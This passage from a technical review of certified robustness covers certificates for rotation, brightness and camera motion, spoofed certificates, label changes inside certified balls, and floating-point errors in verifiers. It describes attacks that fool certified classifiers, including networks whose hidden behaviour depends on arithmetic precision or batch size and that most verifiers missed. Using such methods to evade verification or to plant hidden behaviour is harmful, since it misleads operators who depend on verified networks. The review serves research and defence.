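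The gains from adversarial training were also uneven. The network trained with the l2 radius did better on noise, JPEG compression and pixelation, but worse on fog and contrast and slightly worse on brightness. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the best radius improved accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered images and doesn't use a norm ball, reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C when combined with a consistency penalty. Adding a form of adversarial training based on LPIPS raised this to 89.6%. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that its adversarial training method is more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than competing methods at every severity level.

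All these corruptions are generated by a program, and Taori and colleagues (2020) observed that improvements on synthetic shifts don't necessarily transfer to real ones. Kireev and colleagues likewise found no gain from l2 adversarial training on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, or on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and embroidery. The ordinary network scored 5.9% on ImageNet-A and 33.2% on ImageNet-R, while the adversarially trained network scored 5.5% and 33.2%. Some gains do transfer, as in a 2021 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which training against synthetic blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs.

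A much larger comparison, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), found more evidence of transfer. It evaluated 26 algorithms on eight datasets, with more than 100,000 trained models, and algorithms that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others. Simple handcrafted alterations of the training images gave the best results overall, on both synthetic and real-world data. Several shifts at once usually did more damage than one. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), however, says that handcrafted alterations can't capture the full range of natural variation and often fail under severe corruption. It also notes that networks trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions.

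Given these results, a certified radius is a poor guide for choosing a classifier for use in bad weather. Testing classifiers on images taken in bad weather would measure their performance directly.

### The bounded attacker

Researchers who develop certificates can reply that the norm ball models an attacker who can make only small changes, and was never meant to describe weather or viewpoint. A few thousand foggy photographs are enough to estimate how often a network errs in fog, because nobody chooses the fog to exploit the network's weaknesses. But an attacker looks for those weaknesses and may find a harmful change that random sampling would miss in millions of attempts, so proofs are most valuable against attackers. Cullen and colleagues, who criticize how researchers present certificates, accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker is known to stay within the certified ball.

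Robustness inside the ball can also be defended as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can rotate or repaint a picture can usually also make tiny changes to it, so a network that is vulnerable inside the ball is vulnerable to this stronger attacker too.

These arguments show that robustness inside the ball is necessary against many attackers, but it is sufficient only against those who can't or won't leave the ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) asks which real attackers are limited in this way. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter controls the whole file and can crop it, rotate it or add a border. Someone trying to make a camera misread a road sign can put a sticker on the sign. Neither has any reason to stay within an l2 distance of 1. If the sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes their values by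 half the range from black to white, the l2 length of the change is about 17.

A limit on the size of a change makes more sense for attackers who have to deceive a person as well as the classifier. But an invisible change can still fall outside the certified ball. Raising or lowering every value of an ImageNet picture by one grey level, with the direction chosen separately for each value, moves the picture by 1.52 in l2 distance. Cullen and colleagues note that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 fits this attacker much better, although it still excludes small shifts and rotations that a person would overlook.

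How researchers choose radii also suggests that they seldom have a particular attacker in mind. Risse and colleagues found that certain thresholds had become standard for each dataset, and knew of no published reasons for them. Of 22 robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one threshold. A radius chosen with a real attacker in mind would depend on what that attacker can do, and would be different for a face scanner and an upload filter.

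Cullen and colleagues agree that any certificate improves security, even if it doesn't make a system completely secure, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. That risk doesn't make the proof less valid, and certificates are still useful against an attacker who can alter a digital image but has to keep the changes very small. A certificate against an attacker who rotates or relights the picture would have to cover rotation or lighting. *GSmooth* (2022) provides certificates of this kind and also reports better accuracy on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions it tested.

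## Certificates for rotation, lighting and camera motion

A certificate can cover a large rotation or change in lighting if the proof concerns one kind of change instead of every change below a certain size. Let T(x, a) be the image that a known transformation T makes from image x when its parameter has the value a. For rotation, a is the angle. The certificate then proves that

F(T(x, a)) = F(x) for every a in a stated range.

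As the angle varies from −10 to 10 degrees, the rotated versions of an image trace a curve through image space. The curve soon leaves any norm ball that current methods can certify, but a single number describes each point on it, so the proof has far fewer possibilities to rule out. This approach also avoids the problem of the goldfinch and the pineapple, because a moderate rotation doesn't replace one object with another. (The range still matters, since a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.)

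If a transformation has a finite number of settings, testing them all on an image proves whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. There are 31,417 ways to shift an image by whole pixels over a distance of at most 100 pixels, so checking them all takes fewer runs of the network than one standard smoothing certificate. Angles and brightness vary continuously, so testing every value is impossible.

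### Bounding each pixel over a range of angles

To compute one pixel of a rotated image, software rotates the pixel's position back to the matching point in the original and blends the four original pixels around that point. The pixel's value is therefore a function of the angle. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose this function between two straight lines. They illustrate their method, DeepG, with one pixel of an MNIST digit and angles φ between 0 and 0.785 radians (45 degrees):

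1. Compute the pixel's value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. Find the line that stays below all these values and is closest to them on average. It is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
3. Limit how far the line could rise above the true function between the samples. In each small interval of angles, the program takes the violation at the centre and adds the steepest possible slope times half the width, then subdivides the worst intervals. The result is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
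4. Lower the line by both amounts, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

The upper line works the same way. A verifier then pushes the lines for all pixels through the network, much as interval bound propagation pushes ranges. Lines are better than ranges because they bound each pixel's value at each angle, which excludes many combinations of dark and bright pixels that ranges allow but no rotation produces. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the verifier certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images with lines and 7.1% with ranges. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77.0% and zero.

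Balunović and colleagues exclude misclassified images when calculating these percentages, so the percentages are higher than certified accuracies. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images. The network classified 71.2% of images correctly, so its certified accuracy was about 62.5%.

Training has a large effect on how many images can be certified. For the two-pixel shifts, the verifier certified 12.0% of the digits that an ordinarily trained MNIST network classified correctly. Training on randomly shifted digits raised this to 46.5%, and adding attacked images raised it to 77.0%. The attacked images help because the verifier treats the gap between the two lines as a small amount of noise on each pixel.

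Splitting the range of angles into pieces and certifying each separately makes the lines fit more closely. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) certified 86% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees with pieces 6 degrees wide, and 98% with pieces 1 degree wide, the same as the network's ordinary accuracy. Their program, Super-DeepG, finds the same lines as DeepG without an optimization solver. They prove that the best line must touch at least one sampled point, so the program can use a formula to compute the best line through each point and keep the best one. It also replaces the step-by-step subdivision with a fixed grid that a graphics card processes all at once. Time per MNIST digit fell from 211 seconds to 0.4, partly because Super-DeepG ran on a graphics card and DeepG on an ordinary processor.

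Super-DeepG also certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 18% of Tiny-ImageNet images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network not trained for rotation. These results come from the first 100 test images of each dataset. Even if those were a random sample, the normal approximation would give a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny-ImageNet.

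Other methods differ in how much they rely on tight bounds and how much on splitting. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several line segments. According to Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, this certifies 91% of MNIST digits with 6-degree pieces, but takes 28 seconds per image instead of about one. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses plain ranges, which are looser, and compensates with a very large number of pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for this method, it certified 63% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees in about a second each, using 100,000 pieces. On the network where Super-DeepG reached 65%, it certified at most 23%, even with ten million pieces.

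### Voting over random brightness offsets

Randomized smoothing can also work with transformations if the noise is added to the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) does this for brightness. It draws a random offset from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, adds it to every value in the image, and has the base classifier vote on many such copies.

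Brightening an image by b and then by a random offset is the same as brightening it once by the sum. The vote on the brightened image is therefore the vote on the original with the distribution of offsets moved along by b. The argument for pixel noise then applies in one dimension, and the smoothed answer is constant for every offset b with

|b| < τΦ⁻¹(pA),

where pA is again a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote.

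Suppose τ is 0.4 and the image has 150,528 values, as in ImageNet. To certify an offset of 0.4, or 102 grey levels, the winning label must get slightly more than Φ(1) = 84.1% of the vote. The same offset moves the image by an l2 distance of 0.4 × √150,528, or about 155. With 100,000 samples, smoothing with pixel noise can certify a distance of at most 3.81σ, so the noise on each value would need a standard deviation σ of about 41, which is 41 times the full range from black to white.

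| Brightness offset covered | Share of the vote needed with τ = 0.4 | l2 radius needed | Pixel noise σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 50.4% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 8 grey levels | 53.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| 51 grey levels | 69.1% | 78 | 20 |
| 102 grey levels | 84.1% | 155 | 41 |

The number of pixels affects the last two columns but not the vote. On ImageNet, Li, Rimanic and colleagues report 70.0% certified accuracy for offsets of up to 0.4 in either direction, compared with 72.2% ordinary accuracy for the same smoothed classifier. An undefended network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 18.4% when they searched for harmful offsets in the same range.

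These certificates assume that pixel values can go above white and below black. In a real image file, an offset of 0.4 turns every value above 0.6 into pure white, and darkening the image afterwards can't restore the lost detail. With this clipping, applying two offsets in turn is no longer always the same as applying their sum, so the proof doesn't apply. A longer exposure is also closer to multiplying the values than to adding a constant. One stop more light multiplies a mid-grey value by about 1.37. The method also certifies changes in contrast and brightness together, with a certified accuracy of 61.4% on ImageNet when each varies by up to 40%. That range includes roughly one stop in either direction, if clipping is ignored.

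### Covering a rotation with l2 balls

Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30, because the software blends neighbouring pixels each time. The vote on a rotated image is therefore not the original vote with the angles shifted. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) describe this interpolation error and offer heuristic, distributional and individual guarantees, depending on how they bound it. Only the individual guarantee certifies a particular image.

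For rotation, Li, Rimanic and colleagues go back to pixel noise and cover the curve of rotated images with l2 balls:

1. Rotate the image to N evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. Compute an upper limit M on the l2 distance from any rotated version in the range to the nearest of these N images. This uses a finer grid of angles and a limit on how fast the distance can change between them.
3. Certify each of the N images by ordinary randomized smoothing.
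4. If all N have the same label and a certified radius above M, the smoothed classifier gives that label at every angle in the range.

Covering a curve takes far fewer balls than covering a 26-dimensional set. For the half-width square from the previous section, rotating an ImageNet picture by one degree moves it a distance of about 10, so balls of radius 0.5 must be at most a tenth of a degree apart. About 600 balls cover the range from −30 to 30 degrees. Each ball needs up to 10,000 noisy copies, although the program stops early once the outcome is clear. Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture.

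Li, Rimanic and colleagues report the following certified accuracies, each for 500 test images:

| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% of the range | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Shift, up to 20 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 100 (ImageNet) | 80.8% | 50.0% |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation up to 4 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 6 (ImageNet) | 63.6% | 51.6% |
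| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Enlarging or shrinking, up to 30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |

Gaussian blurs combine like brightness changes, because two in a row equal one stronger blur. *GSmooth* extends smoothing to changes that don't combine this way, including pixelation and other kinds of blur, but with lower certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, the pixel noise that the proof for rotation and scaling requires greatly reduces the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy, to 46.2% in the rotation experiment. Under the strongest attacks that Li, Rimanic and colleagues tried, the smoothed classifier labeled 37.8% of rotated images correctly, barely more than the undefended network's 37.0%. For scaled images, the figures were 36.4% for the smoothed classifier and 49.8% for the undefended network. Unless stronger attacks exist, the undefended network is the better choice for someone who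 cares only about accuracy under rescaling.

### One image and one change at a time

Each of these certificates still covers only the versions of a single image that the transformation produces. A second photograph of the scene, taken with the camera slightly tilted, also contains new sensor noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value moves an ImageNet picture by about 3.9 in l2 distance. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, the certified balls around the rotated images have a radius of at most 1.6. The brightness certificate includes no such balls, so changing one value by one grey level takes an image outside the certified set.

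The certificate guarantees that neither rotation alone nor a brightness change alone will change the classifier's answer. This helps an engineer check a tolerance, such as a camera sitting up to two degrees askew in its bracket.

Covering several changes at once is usually much harder. If a method splits the range of each parameter into ten pieces, two parameters give 100 combinations and six give a million. The bounds also get looser. Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of correctly classified MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but only 34.0% for rotations of up to 5 degrees combined with small changes in size, contrast and brightness. Some combinations reduce certified accuracy only slightly, however. Li, Rimanic and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 70.2% when they added brightness changes of up to 10%.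 When they also allowed arbitrary pixel changes with an l2 length of 0.05, it fell to 64.2%.

Large networks also increase verification time. The verifier that Balunović and colleagues used took an average of 1,652 seconds per image to check rotations of at most 2 degrees on a network of 558,000 neurons.

### Moving the camera

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more in the picture than distant ones and may hide them, so the new picture depends on the shape of the scene. Smoothing methods by Hanjiang Hu and colleagues need a point cloud, a set of measured positions on the surfaces in view, according to Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. Durand and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the scene is flat, as a road sign or a runway nearly is. A point at position (u₀, v₀) in the first picture then appears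 in the second at

u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃),

with a similar formula for v. The nine numbers h come from the camera's movement and the position of the plane. The division produces perspective, which makes distant parts smaller. Durand and colleagues derive limits on how fast each pixel can change as the camera moves, and then bound it with line segments, as other methods do for rotation. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula holds for scenes of any shape.

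The certified ranges are small. An MNIST network from a verification competition had certificates on 76% of images for a sideways turn of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10 degrees. For turns of up to 5 degrees, a CIFAR-10 network had certificates on 7% of images and a traffic-sign network had none. A classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible had certificates on 16% of test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and on 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

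Durand and colleagues take these results as evidence that the networks are vulnerable. That is plausible, but a failed proof doesn't show that a real camera movement would change a network's answer, because the line segments enclose more images than the camera could produce. The runway classifier also wasn't trained for robustness, and such training made a large difference in the experiments of Balunović and colleagues.

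These results vary one movement at a time. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) varies all six together, with three rotations of up to 1 degree and three displacements of up to 1 millimetre, for a network that controls a robot from camera images. Its guarantee is probabilistic and calibrated on offsets drawn independently and uniformly from those ranges. A camera knocked permanently to one side doesn't produce such offsets. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) deals with controllers whose view contains several objects, each of which may change in several ways.

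Many vehicles combine a camera with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with a laser. When an object turns, the camera image and the laser measurements change together, so a certificate has to account for both changes. *COMMIT* (2024) presents what it describes as the first framework for certifying multi-sensor systems against such transformations. In its experiments, current multi-sensor systems were more robust than single-sensor ones, and the way they combined the data made an important difference.

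### Variations learned from examples

All these methods need a formula for the change, and there is no agreed formula for fog, a scratched lens or a worn road sign. The program that generates the fog in CIFAR-10-C could serve as the transformation T, but the certificate would then cover only the fog this program generates. An object the network has never seen isn't a transformed version of any image in the test set, so no choice of T covers it.

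Training for known transformations may still help with other changes. Li, Rimanic and colleagues trained networks for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, then tested them on the most severe corruptions in two benchmarks. On CIFAR-10-C, the networks classified 67.4% of images correctly, compared with 65.6% for AugMix and 53.9% for an undefended network. On ImageNet-C, they reached 21.9%, below AugMix's 25.7%. These figures are test accuracies, and no certificate covers the fog or snow in the test images.

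*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) replaces the formula with a generative model, a network G that learns from examples how images vary. G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and returns a varied version of x. The set of variations is

S(x) = {G(x, z) : z within a given distance of a centre code},

and the property to prove is that the classifier gives the correct label to every image in S(x). A verifier can treat G and the classifier as one long network whose input is the code. The problem is then an ordinary norm-ball proof, but with a ball of codes instead of a ball of images, so a small change in the code can produce a large change in the pixels.

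If the generator never produces dense fog, the proof doesn't cover dense fog, and nothing in the proof reveals the gap. If it produces images that no camera would take, the verifier may fail on those even if the classifier handles every real image correctly. The generator might also change a picture so much that its true label changes, and the proof would then require the classifier to give the wrong answer.

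*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of the specification depends on how well the generator captures real shifts, and that the theory supporting this relies on conditions that may not hold in practice. It adds that the classifiers its method can verify are smaller than popular ones such as ResNet. It proposes that people inspect the learned variations and the counterexamples.

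*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a test of this kind, in which the generator has learned to shear (slant) MNIST digits. Shearing has an exact formula, so anyone can compare the generator's digits with correctly slanted ones. Fog has no such formula, so a generator's foggy images can only be compared with a finite sample of photographs of fog.

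## Experiments in which certified answers are wrong

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant classifier, which is robust everywhere but mostly wrong, to separate robustness from accuracy. Cullen and colleagues adapt this example to randomized smoothing with a classifier that ignores the image and returns one fixed label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34, at every image. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, every answer would be certified and nine out of ten would be wrong.

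Write y(x) for the true label of image x. To conclude that the classifier is right about a nearby image x′, we need three statements:

- F(x′) = F(x), so the answer is constant in the ball.
- F(x) = y(x), so the answer at the centre is correct.
- y(x′) = y(x), so the true label is constant in the ball.

A certificate proves only that the classifier's answer is constant within the certified region. Certified accuracy also requires the answer at the centre to match the label, so the constant classifier would score just 10%. But this measure still relies on the assumption that the true label is the same throughout the region.

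Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate alone gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the image, because correct and incorrect answers can both have one. This is logically right, but a certificate can still be statistical evidence. If certified answers are right more often than uncertified ones on a labelled sample, the same should hold for new images from the same source. But an attacker doesn't draw images at random, and can search for ones whose certified answers are wrong.

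### Spoofed certificates

In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein were apparently the first to search for altered images that a classifier both mislabels and certifies. They called these certificates "spoofed". The changes were much larger than the certified radii, but the images still looked natural. Against smoothed classifiers, the less restricted of their two attacks succeeded on every validation image for which the classifier gave an answer, and the more restricted one succeeded on 98.5% of them. The table gives the average certified radii.

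| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Altered, misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average, which is true in five of the seven settings. In the other two, ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the altered images have clearly smaller radii, perhaps because the group tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels there to save computation.

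Accepting only answers with a large radius, in order to filter out altered images, would tend to reject more unaltered images than altered ones on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the rule would help somewhat, but the two groups' radii overlap a lot. With σ = 1, the averages are 0.40 apart, while the standard deviations are 0.52 and 0.32. Cullen and colleagues say that altered images may tend to have smaller radii, but call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

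The problem isn't specific to smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with a form of interval bound propagation. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, these networks gave a correct, certified answer on 28% to 29% of unaltered images and a wrong, certified answer on about 33% of altered ones. Some of those wrong answers may not have needed an attack, since even SortNet, which certifies more images at this radius, misclassifies 45% of unaltered images. (At 2/255 the paper's table implies that 46% to 50% of the altered images were wrong and certified, although its text says roughly 15%.)

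In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues reported success with much smaller changes. For each classifier and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and certified, and altered them by l2 distances of 2 to 10. With full access to the networks, they attacked three defences: smoothing with one ordinary network, smoothing with an ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model.

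With σ = 0.25, the new attack on the ensemble succeeded about 100% of the time when any wrong label counted as success, and more than 80% of the time when the attacker had to produce a label chosen in advance. The 2020 attack succeeded about 40% and just over 20% of the time in the same tests. With σ = 0.5 or 1, attacks with a label chosen in advance succeeded less often. DensePure was the most resistant of the three, but the new attack succeeded on between 30% and 100% of images, depending on the setting.

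In one example from the paper, the source image has a certified radius of 0.40. After an l2 change of 4, the image is misclassified with a certified radius of 1.23. The 2020 attack changed the same image by 13.28 and got a radius of 1.14. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a change of length 4 would be 2.6 grey levels per value, which people could plausibly overlook. The paper's user study didn't test this, because participants compared images from the two attacks with each other and not with the originals. They chose the newer attack's images as more natural 58% to 74% of the time.

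For the ensemble with σ = 1, however, the spoofed radii stayed below those of the original images. An attack that fails to produce a wrong label may still prevent the classifier from giving the correct one. When Vo and colleagues aimed for a particular label on the single network, with σ = 0.5 and a change of length 2, the classifier abstained on 84% of the altered images.

### Why no certificate is violated

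In the example, both certificates are true. The classifier gives the correct label to every image within 0.40 of the original and the wrong label to every image within 1.23 of the altered one. The two centres are 4 apart, so the balls don't touch. On the straight line between the centres, the label must change somewhere in the middle stretch of length 2.37, which neither certificate covers.

Two certified balls with different labels can never overlap, so certificates do limit spoofing. To turn an image with radius R into a misclassified one with radius T, an attacker has to move it by at least R + T. If an operator accepts only answers with a radius of at least 1, an attacker has to move the image in the example, which has a radius of 0.40, by at least 1.4. This proven minimum rises with both the original image's radius and the operator's threshold, but it doesn't protect against a change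 of 4. An attacker limited to changes smaller than 0.40 can't cause an error on this image.

A certificate on an incoming image doesn't show how far that image already is from the original. Certificates can't distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, because both can be certified (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Et Tu Certifications*). An operator would need to know the distance from the original, but measuring it requires having the original, in which case the operator wouldn't need the altered image.

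### True labels that change inside the ball

A certificate can also be too strong. If a small change to an image alters its correct label, a classifier certified against that change must get one of the two images wrong.

In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a program turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white before a network classifies the image. If a digit is drawn in pure black and white, no l-infinity change below 0.5 alters the network's input, so the classification has a certified radius of almost 0.5, whatever network is used. Someone could then add grey strokes with a brightness of 0.49 to a handwritten 1 so that people see a 4. The program turns those strokes black, so the network still classifies the image as a 1, as the certificate guarantees.

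Tramèr and colleagues tested this on people. They altered 100 MNIST test digits automatically, within an l-infinity distance of 0.3 or 0.4, and one of them altered 50 more by hand with an image editor, trying to change the digit. Forty people then labelled these images, mixed with unaltered digits. The group counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one. This never happened with unaltered digits. At a distance of 0.3, it happened with 21% of the automatically altered images and 26% of the hand-altered ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

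They then ran a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the automatic images it returned the original test label 96% of the time, which is consistent with its certificates, but its answers matched the people's labels on only 63% of them (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images its answers matched on 12%, and guessing would give 10%. A network that never changed its answer would score almost exactly the same, because the people changed their label on 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

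Robust networks agreed with the people less often than undefended networks did. Among altered images whose label had changed at a distance of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the people on 33%, and a network trained on attacked images agreed on none. The sample was small, but the pattern was the same at 0.4 and for changes confined to about 25 pixels. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, but the networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

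A network with this defect can still do very well on the test set because the set contains no faint 4s drawn over 1s. Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. A network can also rely on features that are robust in the dataset but have little to do with which digit is shown. The number of bright pixels, for instance, is a fairly good predictor of an 8 in MNIST and withstands l-infinity changes of 0.4.

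### Why a better distance is hard to find

Replacing the norm with a distance aligned with the true labels, under which labels don't change nearby, would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues proved this in a lemma discussed in the section on natural changes. With an aligned distance, one labelled example of each class, or ten pictures for MNIST, would be enough to label every new image correctly. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

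The lemma requires a distance under which every picture of a cat is closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog. A certificate only requires the true label to stay the same within the certified radius, and an ordinary norm can meet this much weaker condition if the radius is small enough. So the lemma doesn't imply that certified balls contain label changes. It does rule out finding a formula for distance whose balls include every harmless change and no harmful one without first solving the classification problem.

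### Label changes at ordinary radii

The MNIST radii are large. At 0.4, a black pixel can become a visible grey. Yang and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.737 between training digits of different classes, so balls of radius 0.4 around the closest two would overlap, and at most one of those two digits can have a correct certificate at that radius. Because 0.4 is still below 0.737, no certified ball around a training digit contains a training digit from another class, yet the labels still changed. Distances between the images in a dataset evidently overestimate how much an image can change before people label it differently.

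Tramèr and colleagues also cite label changes on other datasets. Sharif and colleagues found that l-infinity changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and Tsipras and colleagues used changes of 32/255 to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. The ImageNet example is the cat that turns into a shower curtain at 16/255. The table compares these radii with the smallest distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. The ImageNet comparison is only a rough guide because they measured that distance on a restricted set of classes.

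| Dataset | l-infinity radius | Share of the smallest distance between classes | Label changes that Tramèr and colleagues report or cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 54% | 37% of automatic attempts, 88% by hand |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 41% | 21% of automatic attempts, 26% by hand |
| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 59% | Blends between classes |
| CIFAR-10 | 25/255 | 46% | Reliable |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 15% | None |
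| ImageNet | 16/255 | 35% | One example |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 9% | None |

In every row with label changes, the radius is at least a third of the smallest distance between classes. The radii that researchers usually certify on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are at most 15% of that distance, and label changes aren't known to be common at those radii. The l2 evidence is similar. The pineapple that replaced a goldfinch was at a distance of 19, five times the largest radius that smoothing with σ = 1 can certify from 100,000 samples.

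Labels can still change at small radii, because some pictures are ambiguous. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, for example, can change its label within a ball of any size. The number of such pictures a system receives depends on its task, and someone would have to measure it with human labellers, as Tramèr and colleagues did for MNIST. They expect the problem to reach harder datasets once researchers can train networks to withstand much larger changes. If they are right, larger certified radii will eventually make this failure more common, and a network certified at 32/255 on CIFAR-10 would probably already have it.

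### Certificates that are false when issued

Most certifiers analyze a network as if it computed with real numbers. In practice, networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of each step is rounded. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1, as does the original order in 64-bit arithmetic. The result of a sum therefore depends on the precision and the order of the steps, and fast software reorders sums to suit the hardware.

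Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to construct counterexamples. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with an exact verifier. For several of the methods that PyTorch, a common software library, uses to compute a layer, they found pairs of images that break the guarantee. In each pair, the verifier certified the ball around one image as safe, but the running network gave a different label to the other image, which was inside that ball.

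Such pairs exist because the verifier's answer must change somewhere between robust and non-robust images. An image's worst-case margin is the predicted class's smallest lead over its closest rival anywhere in the ball. This margin varies continuously with the image and is positive at robust images and negative at others, so some images between them have a positive margin smaller than the rounding error. For these images, the verifier either correctly reports that the ideal network is robust or makes a rounding error of its own, and the running network can predict the rival class somewhere in the ball.

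Ordinary photographs are rarely so close to the point where verification fails. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until it was within about 10^-7 of that point, then searched using random changes of about the same size. One grey level in an image file is roughly 20,000 times larger, so an attacker would have to feed arbitrary numbers to the network to carry out the attack as they did. An attacker limited to standard image files has far fewer images to choose from. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), the rounding error in the certified radius for one MNIST image appeared only in the 13th decimal place. The paper nevertheless finds that rounding invalidates the soundness claims of many certification programs, and that subtracting a small constant from each radius doesn't generally repair them.

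The error can be far larger if an attacker supplies the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a second behaviour in MNIST networks and made it depend on a small sum like the one above. When the precision or the order of the steps was right for the attacker, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. They then gave the networks to ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, using the first 100 test images:

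- All ten missed the behaviour that depended on precision.
- Of three networks that depended on the order of the steps, all ten set-ups caught the easiest, four caught the next, and none caught the hardest.

The hardest network never failed in any of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so that result concerns a possible failure, but the other networks did fail. With the easiest network in PyTorch on a graphics card, accuracy was 0.11% when the computer processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. An operator could therefore test a network thoroughly, change the batch size later and effectively have a different network.

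Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't solve this, because the proof would apply to an ideal network rather than the one that actually runs. Szász and colleagues attribute the problem to the order and precision of the network's arithmetic operations rather than to rounding errors inside the verifier. For a company that trains its own network, the risk comes mostly from the tiny margins that Jia and Rinard exploited. The risk is more serious for anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network.

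### Repairs for numerical errors

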